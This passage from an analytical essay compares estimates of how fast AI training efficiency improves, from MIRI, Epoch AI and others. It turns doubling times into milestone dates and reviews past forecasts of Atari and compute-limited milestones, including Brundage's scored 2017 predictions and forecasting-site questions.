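| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6-fold | 5 months | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | about 10-fold | 4 months | 1.7 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months | 1.0 to 1.5 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability after a model first reaches it. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires a guess about how the old methods would have performed with today's compute,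 as Hernandez and Brown's effective compute does.

Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the result is possible and can use the first model to produce training data for a smaller one, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using about 3% of its training compute. This more than thirtyfold reduction depends on already having the larger model, so that model's developer could not necessarily have saved as much.

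MIRI's figure covers catch-up progress and includes later training that *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a method that differs from both. It uses 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, then attributes the remaining gains to better software. When it instead tracks the least compute needed for each capability, as MIRI does, its estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

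MIRI's results vary even more, from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the capability level. The median of its main results is 16-fold and a weighted average is 57-fold. Much of that difference comes from one level, and leaving it out reduces the weighted average to about 25-fold. The trend for that level starts with Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. MIRI acknowledges that methods didn't improve tenfold in that week.

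A commenter on MIRI's analysis objected that models like Grok 3 make poor starting points, since their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the median was still 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The median therefore seems more trustworthy, but both figures may be too high because newer developers may train their models specifically for the tests. Newer models also often do more computation before they answer, which raises their scores without counting as training compute.

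Some estimates agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three between 3-fold and 4-fold a year. They provide less independent confirmation than they seem to, because they measure different things. One is from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one comes from the falling price of using trained models.

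Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. As a check, it compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that better training data explains much of the gain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives this some support, reporting that most of the innovations Gundlach's group tested saved less than tenfold in total.

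A catch-up rate is the right one for predicting how soon other developers will reproduce a capability, and 10-fold to 20-fold a year is a reasonable estimate from this evidence. A forecast of the frontier should use a lower rate, because the leading developer can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Neither rate applies to agents that learn a game from scratch. They generate their own experience, so they don't benefit from better collections of text, and the usual rules don't let them learn from a stronger agent.

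### From a doubling time to a date

A milestone that requires a 100-fold saving requires log2(100), or 6.64, doublings of efficiency. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

| Doubling time | Wait for a 100-fold saving | Wait if methods already save 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 10.0 years | 5.0 years |

The last column shows why a forecast should start from the best method available today instead of the date of the old agent. DQN dates from February 2015, so even an 18-month doubling time would have produced a 100-fold saving by early 2025. The model milestone proposed earlier has a deadline at the end of 2028 and requires an average doubling time of no more than 25 months. That looks easy compared with the published trends, but those trends count frames, and compute may have fallen more slowly.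 A forecast should also allow for a delay between when a result becomes possible and when someone tries it.

Extrapolating these trends far enough gives impossible results. Dorner found that the experience needed to reach a score of 400 on Walker Walk, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk from images, halved every five months. At that rate, an agent would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, and from half a sample five months after that. Reaching a single sample would take about 16 halvings, which implies that the trend starts from a record of roughly 50,000 samples.

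The same would happen with Atari. The milestone's budget allows about 500,000 decisions per game if an agent divides its compute as DQN did. Ten more doublings of efficiency would cut that to about 500 decisions, or 33 seconds of play. An agent with no prior knowledge would hardly have time to discover what earns points in most games. An agent that had already learned from other games might manage it, but the milestone excludes them.

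Progress may deviate from the trend well before it reaches such a limit. Dorner mentions that commercial use of reinforcement learning could speed it up by giving companies a reason to train with less experience. Progress could also slow down if recent gains came mostly from tuning, since tuning has diminishing returns and good settings often don't carry over to new problems.

### How have such forecasts turned out?

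Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a set of dated forecasts in January 2017 and scored them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). They are unusually useful because several concern Atari and one concerns an agent with limited experience. Brundage extended earlier trends by eye and gave an 80% chance that the best median Atari score would be between 300% and 500% of the human reference by the end of 2017. He gave a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%, and a 60% chance that the best mean score would be between 1,500% and 4,000%.

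All three forecasts came true. Ape-X, an agent that collects experience on many machines at once, reached a median of 434%. But it used far more resources than earlier agents. Dorner lists 22.8 billion frames per game for Ape-X, 114 times DQN's 200 million. Among agents with resources comparable to those of 2016, the best result Brundage knew of was Rainbow's 223%, well below his forecast range. Marc Bellemare, who helped create the Atari test environment, told him that none of the three forecasts would have come true in a comparison at equal compute.

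Brundage evaluated his 12 forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. He scored 0.22, but would have scored 0.31 if the three Atari forecasts had specified equal compute and failed. The trend he extended included growing compute budgets, so it could predict Atari scores correctly without predicting better methods.

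On efficiency, he forecast a 70% chance that an agent would match A3C, a 2016 agent, using 5% as much data. Both he and Bellemare judged that Rainbow had achieved this, but they had trouble working out how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which would have made Rainbow miss narrowly, and then found evidence for about a billion. The judgment therefore depended on a threefold uncertainty in A3C's data use. The forecast also concerned only data, so its success doesn't show that the compute needed fell 20-fold too.

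Brundage's clearest failed forecast on Atari was for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an agent must complete many steps before it earns any reward. He gave a 70% chance that an agent would score above 120% of the human reference, and none did so reliably. All his errors in 2017 overestimated progress. He forecast more accurately where he could extend a measured trend than where he relied on expert opinion or on how popular a research area seemed.

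Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2016 survey, the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of being able to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games by 2021, and a 50% chance by 2026. In April 2020, AI Impacts judged in *Atari early* (2020) that this was more likely than not already feasible. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, with no limit on compute. Agent57 outperformed the testers on the 57 standard games that year, but only with an enormous amount of experience. The early result is therefore good evidence about what a rich laboratory could achieve, but much weaker evidence about efficiency. Rethink Priorities calculated a Brier score of 0.21 across the survey's short-term milestones, close to Brundage's.

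Forecasting sites have asked a few questions with explicit budgets. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* sets a limit of 30 minutes, and its median forecast was at one point June 2025. In a later version, *AI rapidly learning to play a simple game* (2021), the median was January 2026, with the middle half of forecasts running from March 2025 to May 2027. The 30-minute limit needs a careful definition because half an hour of play at normal speed is 108,000 frames, about a quarter of the Atari 100k limit, while half an hour of computing with a fast simulator can cover billions.

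Manifold's *When will SOTA for Atari 100k pass human median and mean score* limits experience to 100,000 samples and requires results on all 57 games. Most researchers who use that limit test only 26 games, so a good enough method could exist long before anyone publishes the results needed to settle the question. Entrants may also use different settings for each game and unlimited compute. A third kind of question limits how long an AI agent has to do research. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), which is about RE-Bench, allows between 8 and 32 hours. In one version with only 13 forecasters, the median was March 2027.

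MIRI made the most direct forecast about training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on a combined index of ten tests after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI predicted that a year later some model would score at least 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and gave an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The commenter who had criticised MIRI's method disagreed sharply with it about the evidence but made a similar forecast of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a 13-fold reduction. The deadline has passed, but judging the forecasts fairly requires scores from the version of the index they used, because its makers change the tests over time.

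These examples are too few to show how accurate forecasts of compute-limited milestones usually are. They show that a milestone with a compute limit and one without can have opposite outcomes in the same year.

### What should an early or late result change?

When an AI system reaches a milestone earlier than expected, forecasters should raise their estimate of the rate of progress on that task. They should adjust their forecast of general capability much less, because progress on one task is only loosely related to progress on others.

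Some invented probabilities show how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose general progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Benchmark progress has a 70% chance of being fast if general progress is fast, and a 40% chance if general progress is slow. The milestone has an 80% chance of being met on time if benchmark progress is fast, and a 40% chance if benchmark progress is slow. The chance of meeting it on time is then 68% when general progress is fast and 56% when it is slow. By Bayes' rule, meeting the milestone raises the probability of fast general progress from 50% to 55%, and missing it lowers that probability to 42%.

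How an agent met the milestone also matters. If a new learning rule worked at several compute budgets and on tasks its designers hadn't seen, it is reasonable to expect gains elsewhere. If someone retuned an old method, the compute saving was probably available years earlier, so the estimate of past efficiency should be revised, but there is little reason to expect faster progress. An early success that used more compute than the milestone allowed is mainly evidence about compute budgets.

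A missed deadline can mean that the problem is hard or that nobody worked on it. Serious attempts help distinguish the two, especially if the researchers report how much compute they needed. Suppose the best attempt at a 100-fold compute saving reaches 60-fold. That is 5.9 of the 6.6 doublings needed, so the doubling time is only about 12% longer than the milestone required, which should hardly change a general forecast. Ten well-funded attempts that all stopped at threefold would be a much stronger reason to expect slow progress, at least on similar tasks.

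Even a large revision to the efficiency trend changes the growth of effective compute only modestly. If physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute doubles about 3.6 times a year. If several early milestones justified raising the number of efficiency doublings by a fifth, the total would rise 9%, to 3.9. The revision would matter more to a small developer with a fixed budget, whose effective compute could grow only through better chips and better methods.
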